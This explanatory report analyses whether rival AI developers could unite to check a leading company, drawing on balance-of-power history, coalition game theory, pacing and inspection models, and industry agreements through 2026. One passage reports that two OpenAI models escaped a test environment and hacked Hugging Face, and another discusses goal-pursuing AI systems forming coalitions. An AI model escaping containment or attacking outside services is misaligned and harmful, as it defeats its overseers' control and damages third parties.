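The expectation that rivals will unite comes largely from the study of international relations. In a passage that Schweller quotes, the theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power provokes others to oppose it. European states, for example, formed coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

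The pattern is less general than those examples suggest. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared how coalitions formed over five centuries in the European system, where the great powers were neighbours with armies, and in the worldwide system of sea powers. States in Europe often allied against a power that threatened to dominate, but they did so much less often at sea. When sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it.

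Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what the leader wants. A dominant land power can take its neighbours' territory, whereas sea powers care more about access to markets. On this view, the size of a lead matters less than whether others expect it to harm them. An AI company that sells its models to everyone looks more like a sea power, and its customers may want it to succeed.

That comparison could change if the company stopped selling. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader becomes secretive and keeps its best technology for itself, so others no longer gain much from its success. They might then form the coalition that open trade had prevented. But secrecy also makes the lead harder to see, and rivals are unlikely to unite against an advantage they don't know about.

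Evidence from outside modern Europe gives even less support to the idea of an automatic balance. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies of international systems, spanning more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency for systems to return to balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC, although they had repeatedly allied against it. A related book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers cases in Greece, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia.

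The eight case studies refute the strongest version of the claim, that rivals always stop a state before it dominates. But we can't estimate the probability that a coalition will form from eight cases, and ancient kingdoms are very different from software companies.

A very large lead may deter opposition altogether. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful, when most scholars expected other powers to challenge it soon. He reasoned, in a passage quoted in Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), that no other major power could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none was likely to invite its hostility. As long as opposing the leader would do them too much harm, lesser powers had good reason to side with it.

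Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) wrote in *American Primacy in Perspective* that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined. They argued that several coalitions had prevented a state from becoming dominant, but none had toppled a state that was already dominant. A new alliance against the United States would have to organise while America watched, and each member would command its own forces, whereas a single government commanded America's.

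Brooks and Wohlforth also pointed to geography. America is far from the other major powers, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to one another or to other strong states, so any of them that built up enough strength to challenge America would frighten its neighbours first. They dismissed the "strategic partnership" between China and Russia as mostly rhetoric, because neither country had accepted a commitment that risked a real confrontation with America.

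Their claim about timing is the most relevant one for a soft takeoff. If a coalition can prevent dominance but not reverse it, the trailing developers have to act while the leader is still rising. The pooling example has a similar threshold. When a third of the pool's compute is wasted, the four rivals can match the leader only while its share is 40% or less. Even if all four join, they advance at 0.90 times the leader's pace when its share is 45%, and at 0.82 times when it is 50%. The leader can pass 40% through ordinary chip purchases that nobody has particular reason to notice.

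Critics agree that no grand alliance formed against the United States but deny that other states simply accepted its dominance. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), argued that scholars such as Wohlforth had looked only for military opposition and new great powers, and had overlooked less visible methods. These include "leash-slipping", in which a state builds enough strength to act without the leader's approval. A trailing AI developer might do the equivalent by securing its own chips and ending its reliance on the leader's models.

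More recent events also count against the idea that a large lead is permanent. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the United States is no longer the single dominant power because it faces constraints that a sole superpower would not. American officials worry that they can't meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and they are trying to enlist India and Japan against China.

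This is better evidence for internal balancing than for coalitions. China became a serious rival mainly through its own growth, while the United States looked for allies. If AI follows the same pattern, a leading developer is more likely to be checked by one strong runner-up with enough money and compute than by an alliance of weak ones. But such a runner-up takes time to grow, and it may have less time than China had under American dominance.

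Weaker states don't necessarily submit to a dominant one, even when they don't form a coalition against it. Monteiro agreed that no state could match the United States, but noted that it had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. He also thought other nuclear powers could still deter it. Similarly, a leading AI developer might face no opposing coalition and still be unable to coerce some rivals.

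### How far companies resemble states

States usually resist conquest because it would end their independence. A company's owners, however, may be glad to sell for a high enough price, and its researchers can move to the leader and earn more. Trailing companies should therefore be more willing than states to join their strongest competitor, and less willing to make sacrifices to oppose it.

Unlike states, companies are also subject to a government. A trailing developer can complain to regulators, lobby for restrictions on the leader or wait for the state to step in, all of which are easier than merging with competitors. But if every rival relies on the government, none of them prepares for it to support the leader, perhaps to keep the country's strongest company ahead of foreign ones.

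The comparison otherwise holds fairly well. The companies just behind the leader often compete more with one another than with the leader, since they want the same customers, investors and staff. This resembles the regional rivalries that Brooks and Wohlforth described. A runner-up may prefer coming a distant second over helping its closest competitor survive.

Nationality would divide the rivals further. Some of the developers behind the American leaders are Chinese, and the United States is trying to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips or training on American models' answers. A pool of American and Chinese companies would need the approval of two governments that are hostile to each other. If one of the four rivals in the example is Chinese and can't join, the remaining three advance at 1.06 times the leader's pace at best, and at 0.87 times if they waste a third of their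 compute.

Companies can sign a contract faster than states can ratify a treaty, but they might have less time to act. States had years or decades to notice that one of them was becoming dominant, while an AI developer's rivals might have months. Past coalitions may also have formed because the danger was easy to see, such as an army on the border, whereas a lead in AI may show up only in the leader's research budget.

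If governments nationalise the leading companies, the comparison with states becomes much closer, because states will then be deciding whether to form alliances. The evidence from sea powers may become less relevant, because a government that put the best AI into its armed forces would look much more like a threatening neighbour than a seller of software.

AI systems that pursue their own goals might form coalitions too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that if each system were better at producing some things than others, a system that attacked and failed could lose access to trade. That threat works like a denial coalition that forms after the attack. It deters an attacker that might lose, but not one almost certain to win. They also hope that people could keep some influence as junior partners in such alliances, as small states sometimes do. This would require at least some of the AI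 systems to want people's support.

### Merging the Western projects

The most detailed analysis of a large pool, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concerns a merger that would include the leader. It examines whether Western countries should combine their projects to build AI at human level and beyond. China would see this as a leader growing stronger, while the West's smaller developers would see it as a way to avoid being left behind. The merger would work in much the same way as a coalition of trailing developers.

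The main argument for a merger is that combined compute would speed up the Western project and lengthen its lead over China. The West could then slow down when AI was becoming dangerous and still be ahead. Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative than several. China might try to hold back the Western project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. China might also merge its own projects.

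A rival merger could cancel the advantage gained by merging. Suppose three Western projects have 20 units of compute each, three Chinese projects have 10 each, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The best Western project advances 1.41 times as fast as the best Chinese one. If only the Western projects merge, the ratio rises to 2.45. If the Chinese projects then merge too, it falls back to 1.41, and both sides move 1.73 times as fast as before. If the Western merger wastes a third of its compute and the Chinese merger wastes none, the ratio falls to 1.15. The West would then have a smaller advantage than it started with, and everyone would have less time to make AI safe.

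A coalition of trailing developers runs the same risk. The leader might respond by buying a rival that had not yet joined, or by asking its government to back it against the others. A cautious leader might also stop selling its models in response, and the coalition's members would then learn less from them.

Forethought considers security another uncertain benefit. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help protecting them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and try harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate projects had together.

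The strongest objection is the one Kokotajlo raised in 2019, that a successful coalition concentrates power. With several projects, more people understand the technology well enough to expose misconduct, and each company has to sell good products to keep its customers. A single project would have neither check and would work closely with one government, which Forethought thinks would make a coup easier. A merged project could promise to let other companies sell access to its models and to accept limits on its own power, but it could break those promises without losing business to a competitor. The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

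Forethought doubts the view that the rising cost of training AI makes a merger inevitable. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their training costs even if they split the revenue equally. Antitrust law discourages monopolies by default, and a government can work with several companies through defence contracts without merging them.

Forethought proposes that governments limit the leader's advantage directly. They could require it to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also require it to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one (effective compute is adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, its rivals would never be more than about a year behind, or about two months behind if it grew tenfold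 every two months. Rivals would get much of the benefit of a pool without having to organise one, but a government would have to impose the rule on a company it might be relying on to stay ahead of China.

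## Whether a coalition would hold together

Trailing developers that unite against the leader have to divide whatever they win, and the leader can try to break them up by offering one of them a better deal. Game theorists judge whether any division could survive such offers by looking at the game's core, which is the set of divisions where no group of players could make all its members better off by leaving. If the core is empty, every division gives some group a reason to leave.

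### One leader and three rivals

Suppose control of the AI market is worth 100. The leader can win it with the help of any one of three rivals, and all three rivals together can win it without the leader. Game theorists call this an apex game.

No division of the 100 is in the core, meaning that some group could always do better by leaving. The leader and the first rival can win 100 by themselves, so they would reject any division that gave them less in total. A division that satisfies them gives the other two rivals nothing. The leader and the second rival can also win 100 by themselves, so the first rival must get nothing too. The leader would then have to get everything, but in that case the three rivals could do better by uniting.

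If the three rivals unite and take 33.3 each, the leader can offer one of them 40 and keep 60. The other two can win the defector back with 45 and take 27.5 each, but then the leader can offer one of those two 30. However the rivals divide the 100, at least one of them gets no more than a third, so the leader can always offer that member more than the coalition does. With ten rivals, at least one would get no more than a tenth, so the leader could win it over with an even smaller offer.

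The leader's own alliances are just as fragile. If it gives its partner anything less than the full 100, the two excluded rivals can offer that partner slightly more and still gain. This instability doesn't require an unusually strong player. *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) notes that the core is also empty when equals divide a fixed amount by majority vote.

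An empty core doesn't determine who will win, and theorists disagree. *Two-Stage Bargaining with Reversible Coalitions* (Montero, 2002) cites earlier models in which the rivals always unite and the leader gets nothing. In Montero's own model, players form a coalition before they negotiate the split, and they can form a different one if the talks fail. With three rivals, the coalition against the leader forms only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the leader teams up with one rival and keeps two-thirds of the total, so on average the leader gets half and each rival gets a sixth. The leader may do worse if it can add partners later, because the first rival to join would expect its own share to shrink when others joined.

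In the laboratory, weak players are even more willing to side with the strong one. Fréchette and his co-authors had groups of five divide $60, with three votes for one player and one vote for each of the others. In one version, a player proposed a complete split and the group voted on it. When a weak player's winning coalition had no more members than it needed, theory predicted that it would include the strong player 25% of the time. It did so 70% of the time among beginners and 74% among experienced players. Weak players had good reason to choose the strong player, because they kept about half of the money when they did and about a third when they teamed up with one another.

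### Whether anyone can trust the leader's offer

Those players knew that they would receive the share they had voted for. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested what happens without that guarantee, in a game with one strong player and three weak ones. When players agreed on the coalition and the split together, the strong player did well, and giving that player extra votes made little difference. In another version, players chose the coalition first and settled the split afterwards. Approving a split required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes, so a strong player with more than twice a weak player's votes could dictate the split to a single partner.

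For example, if each weak player has 2 votes, a strong player with 3 votes has 60% of the votes in a pair and needs its partner's consent. With 5 votes, it has 71% and can keep everything. The same coalitions can win in both cases, but in the second the weak players have reason to avoid the strong one. Ke and colleagues found that weak players did avoid the strong player, which earned significantly less as a result. Letting players announce beforehand how they meant to divide the money did not solve the problem.

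An AI leader could face the same distrust, because winning may make it so powerful that nobody can force it to keep its promises. A rival in the apex game can get 33.3 from the coalition and at most 100 from the leader, so no promise will persuade it if it thinks the leader is less than one-third likely to pay. The leader can avoid this problem by paying in advance, but only with what it already has. A widening lead therefore lets the leader promise more but makes its promises harder to believe.

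The coalition can also use contracts to discourage its members from leaving. If a member had to pay 40 for leaving, the leader would have to offer more than 73.3 to lure it away, which would still leave the leader with almost 26.7 instead of nothing. To deter the leader, the penalty would have to reach 66.7, twice what the member earns from the coalition, and courts might not enforce a penalty that large. Even without an enforceable contract, a rival may refuse to switch sides at any price because it belongs to a hostile country or thinks the leader would be dangerous.

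### Coalitions that split after winning

A coalition that defeats the leader may break apart afterwards. In a Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson imagined 100 parties, each with an equal share of world output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, until only two parties are left after seven rounds. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that no group outgrow the rest.

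Davidson gave four reasons why the worry might not stop a coalition:

- Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage a coup do, although a coup makes the next one more likely.
- A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might unite them, and no smaller group might find an equally strong cause that excluded the others.
- They might use AI to make binding promises never to split.
- The winner might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

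He found ideology and government power the most convincing reasons a coalition might hold together. Both work better for states than for companies. A bloc of democracies may share a cause, but companies that compete for the same customers have less reason to stay together, and only a government that backed their coalition could forbid them to leave.

A coalition can also hold together without any promises. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies groups that rule by force of numbers and can't make enforceable agreements. It finds that ruling pairs are almost never stable, because the stronger member can throw out the weaker, but groups of three can be. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007), by the same economists, requires a lasting coalition to be strong enough to beat any challenger and to contain no smaller group that could profitably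 take over.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of power and its rivals have 5, 4 and 3. Together the rivals have 12, enough to beat the leader. If the two strongest rivals expelled the weakest, the strongest could then expel the other, so the second-strongest has no reason to join in. Every other pair has the same problem. Joining the leader is no safer, because the leader is stronger than any two rivals combined and could discard them. The rivals stay together because each fears being next. The lack of enforceable promises lets the strong dominate the weak, but here it also protects the coalition, because the rivals can't rely on the leader's offers.

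The same logic would stop Davidson's chain of splits early. If the 100 parties were nearly equal in power, groups of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 would be stable, because any faction large enough to take over such a group would itself soon split. Far-sighted parties could therefore form a bloc of 63 and split no further. But the bloc would hold only if they all foresaw the same sequence of betrayals. A faction that wrongly believed it could stay together might still betray the others.

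### Why a pact with the leader is different

All these games divide a fixed prize, but a restraint pact could increase the total, because everybody benefits from avoiding a disaster. In the apex game, a stable division exists if all four developers together would produce at least 166.7, two-thirds more than the 100 a winning faction gets. The leader could then take 66.7 and each rival 33.3. The leader and any one rival would have 100 between them, as would the three rivals, so no winning faction could do better by leaving.

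Such a division protects only against members who leave openly. A member of a restraint pact can claim to be holding back while it advances in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the temptation with payoffs in which only the order matters. People who favour racing seem to assume that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does.

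Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view underestimates the dangers of racing and exaggerates the chance of dominating the loser. They lower the payoff from racing together to 1 and the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint. A side that is certain its rival will hold back then does equally well whether or not it races. But racing is still better if the rival races, so even slight distrust is a reason to race. For a pact to be secure, racing alone must have a lower payoff than joint restraint, which they suggest enforceable penalties could achieve.

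### Two firms that share a risk

When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, it was unclear whether competing companies would keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and prepared institutions, improves at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far ahead of safety that firm is. A firm "races" if it develops at full speed and "paces" if it keeps level with safety.

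A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. By pacing, a firm gives up 1 − g of speed. If both firms pace, each loses profit growth of only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of its own. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the thresholds in the model's main result:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing.
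- Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does best to do what the other does.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Here, "risk" means the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as attractive as it is under the real, changing risk. The table applies the model to an example in which α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The last column shows how long a firm's progress can stay hidden before pacing breaks down.

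| Rate of disaster | Chance of disaster in one unit of time | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest hidden delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Racing | None |
| 0.7 | 50% | Racing and pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 59% | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 67% | Pacing | Any |

These thresholds are very high risks, but they fall as safety improves faster. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers them from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then give up little speed by pacing, so a smaller risk is enough to justify it. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace.

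At moderate risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that will never slow down ends up with 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach.

In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. It waits at the edge of what is safe while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance together. The leader accepts this because a disaster would be worse for it than losing the lead. But if it has already gone far beyond what is safe, it never stops, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Restraint is therefore harder to start the longer the leader has been racing.

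A coalition is even harder to sustain when progress is hidden. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed throughout the delay before deployment and keep the lead it has built, even if its rival races from then on. Mutual racing also becomes a possible equilibrium at every level of risk, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. METR's staff at Anthropic could serve this purpose, but only if they reported a sudden acceleration quickly enough for rivals to respond.

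The model leaves out the main danger of a widening lead, which is that one firm might win outright. The leader earns more than its rival but can never shut it down. If a secret lead could become decisive, firms would gain more by cheating, and pacing would require a higher risk or a shorter delay. The model also has only two firms, so no outsider can keep racing while they pace. On the other hand, its firms care only about their own profits. A company that also cared about harm to others would pace at a lower risk.

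### Paying for inspections between two countries

Gan's agreement game has two countries as players, and one of them can gain a lasting strategic advantage over the other. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. One is six months behind when the pause begins. Inspectors look for secret advances, and each country pays for the inspections.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the much larger value of controlling what follows, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. That chance is 10% when neither country advances, 20% when one does and 40% when both do. Gan chose the numbers as an illustration and had no data to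 base them on.

A country caught cheating in time has to race after all and gets a payoff of 1.0. Cheating is therefore no longer better than cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so cooperation is possible if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating lower neither country's payoff by more than 1.5.

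The cost of deterrence rises during the pause because chips keep accumulating and the follower's catch-up time shrinks, so inspectors have to search harder to find a secret programme before it catches up. The cost to each country is 0.86 at the start, 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after 24. It passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months, and after that both countries would rather race than bear it.

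| Cost of monitoring | Cost of deterrence at the start | Shortest catch-up time at which cooperation is possible | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.43 | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Main example | 0.86 | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Double | 1.72 | 13.79 months | It can't start |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because by then too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up and the game no longer applies. The main example shortens to 10.9 months if a country takes two months to restart its programme after a warning, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, the time to respond would stop shrinking.

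At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government might refuse to rely on the agreement. For a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, inspections would cost about 5.2 at the start, far more than the 1.5 the government gains. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes its frozen AI. But even if the leader waited out the whole pause while the follower advanced, it would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field, because it progresses much faster once it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile in the example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

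The agreement's terms could also help it last. If they required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would become safer and more valuable, and in the main example it would last until month 25.5. Even then, signing would not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it does at intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### More risk does not always help

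A higher risk of disaster always favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's it can undermine the agreement. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimates, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% under full cooperation. At first the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to respond is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. The agreement would have to last the first six months without a credible deterrent.

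The two models disagree partly because they treat a lone racer differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that cheats by racing alone faces the full risk. In Gan's model, one country advancing alone is less dangerous than two, so a country may hope to cheat and survive. Gan's agreement is also shorter when the risk is too low. If racing carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, countries gain so little from stopping that they can cooperate for just 0.1 months.

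Gan assumes that the price of monitoring stays constant, which may be optimistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a related problem in a proposal for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage or attack data centres. They expect this to slow AI for a while but not to stop it permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Inspectors would then have many smaller sites to search, which could raise the price of monitoring. In Gan's example, doubling that price prevents an agreement, so even a moderate rise could shorten one considerably.

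### How a widening lead affects a pact

A follower that is far behind needs longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time. Cooperation is harder to start between near-equals. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up too quickly for cooperation to start at the main example's price, though cooperation could start at half that price. If the two are level in both computing power and capability, cooperation can start only if a cheater would need a substantial lead before it could dominate. Cooperation lasts 12.4 months if the required lead is a year of full-speed progress, but it can't start if the required lead is six months.

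A growing lead seems to make a pact easier to keep, but it also gives the follower less to gain from one. The main example assumes that each country would control half of what followed a race. If the leader instead expects to control 55%, cooperation ends at month 10.8 rather than month 18.9. If it expects 60%, cooperation ends at month 2.9. A pause that keeps the follower in a bad position is worth less to it, so it has more reason to cheat. It would also be willing to pay less for inspections. The leader could offer to share more of the benefits, but the follower would have to believe that the leader would still do so after the pause.

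Gan's figures apply less directly to companies, which can't inspect one another's data centres the way governments can, and which may need permission to coordinate at all. Employees who move between companies would make secret advances harder to hide. But a company that discovered a rival's advance might be unable to respond in time, because a rival's small lead can leave it without the customers and investors it needs to restart.

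## Alliances among AI developers and in other industries

AI developers have made many agreements with one another, but few would slow down a leader. Some of these agreements help the leading companies stay ahead of followers, and others give trailing companies a stake in the leader's success.

The oldest of these promises, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, would strengthen the leader. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

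OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race that left no time for safety. But in the earlier pooling example, a rival that kept a promise to help the leader would raise the leader's pace by 17%, so the other three rivals would fall from 0.61 to 0.52 times the leader's pace.

The trigger is also hard to apply in a soft takeoff. When companies are only weeks apart, each can believe it will get there first. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough or careful enough to deserve help.

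In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as one of the company's safeguards. Euronews (2026) noticed that OpenAI's new April 2026 principles left it out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

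### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI safety and security. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and a later *Progress Update* describe an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

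Sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The members don't combine research to build better models. Warnings about dangerous capabilities might still help trailing developers slightly by revealing what a rival's model can do.

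In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share methods for detecting Chinese companies that distil their models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Frontier Model Forum*. This is a denial coalition, but the leading companies formed it to keep followers from learning from them. Sharing these methods makes it harder for a follower to switch to a less protected model, but xAI, whose Grok models are also on the American agencies' list, is not a member.

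### Joint projects among those behind

Trailing developers have mostly cooperated on open-weight models. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than fifty companies, universities and other organisations. It supports open tools and research but does not combine its members' data centres to train a rival to the best closed models.

Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, comes closer to a pooling coalition. Nvidia and eight smaller developers, including France's Mistral and the American company Thinking Machines, agreed to build open models together, starting with one that Mistral and Nvidia would train on Nvidia's computing power. Nearly nine months later, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the leader and came from Amazon, which was not in the coalition. Nvidia is also unlikely to organise a campaign against the leading companies,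 because they are among its largest customers and it gains if followers buy more chips, whether or not they catch up.

Projects that depend on public money have been much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brought together twenty European universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for European languages. Its budget was €37.4 million, about as much as Anthropic took in every six hours in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union provided a little over half of that budget.

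An earlier project, BigScience, involved more than a thousand researchers and used a French public supercomputer. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. Both projects had worthwhile aims other than winning a race, such as serving neglected languages and letting outsiders study how large models work. They show that researchers from many institutions can train a model together, but they don't show that such a group can catch a leader.

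### Rivals that supply the leader

Trailing companies have committed much more money to deals with the leaders than to joint projects of their own. Amazon and Google build competing models, but both have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Amazon's investment had reached $8 billion by the end of 2024. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. By September 2026 Anthropic was also a major customer of Elon Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

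This is bandwagoning for profit. A company whose own models trail can earn more by renting out its chips than by using them to train another trailing model. The investors would also lose as both suppliers and shareholders if they joined a denial coalition.

The same deals give the suppliers some power over Anthropic. They could raise prices, refuse to expand or decline to renew a contract. But Anthropic buys from several of them, so no single supplier could do much damage, and long contracts make a sudden embargo difficult. If Anthropic's lead became alarming, the suppliers could slow it down, but they would have a strong financial reason not to.

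### What the companies have agreed about pace

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The following week, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development because, they said, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

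In their open letter, the lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That made it easier to attract signatures from people who disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

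Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, which would pause similar work. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. No company has signed an agreement this strict.

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their endorsements committed them to much less than slowing down. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges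 slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each company would give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that some of the second was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

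Seventeen days later, chief executives and other leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

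The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding, and it does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. At the same event, he described AI as a contest that would probably have no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed quickly because the accord did not require any of them to weaken its position against a rival.

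Anthropic went further on its own in November. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model to help build the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to turn stronger versions of such measures into law.

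| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Under way | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Signed, but voluntary | Six companies |
| Six-week delay in training the next model | Under way | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | On trial | Anthropic |
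| Legal wait of about 60 to 90 days | Proposed | Nobody is bound |
| Official power to block training or internal use | Proposed | Nobody is bound |
| Limits on pace agreed between companies | Proposed | Nobody is bound |
| Limits on pace agreed with China | Proposed | Nobody is bound |

The United States and China established a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September. But both governments rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

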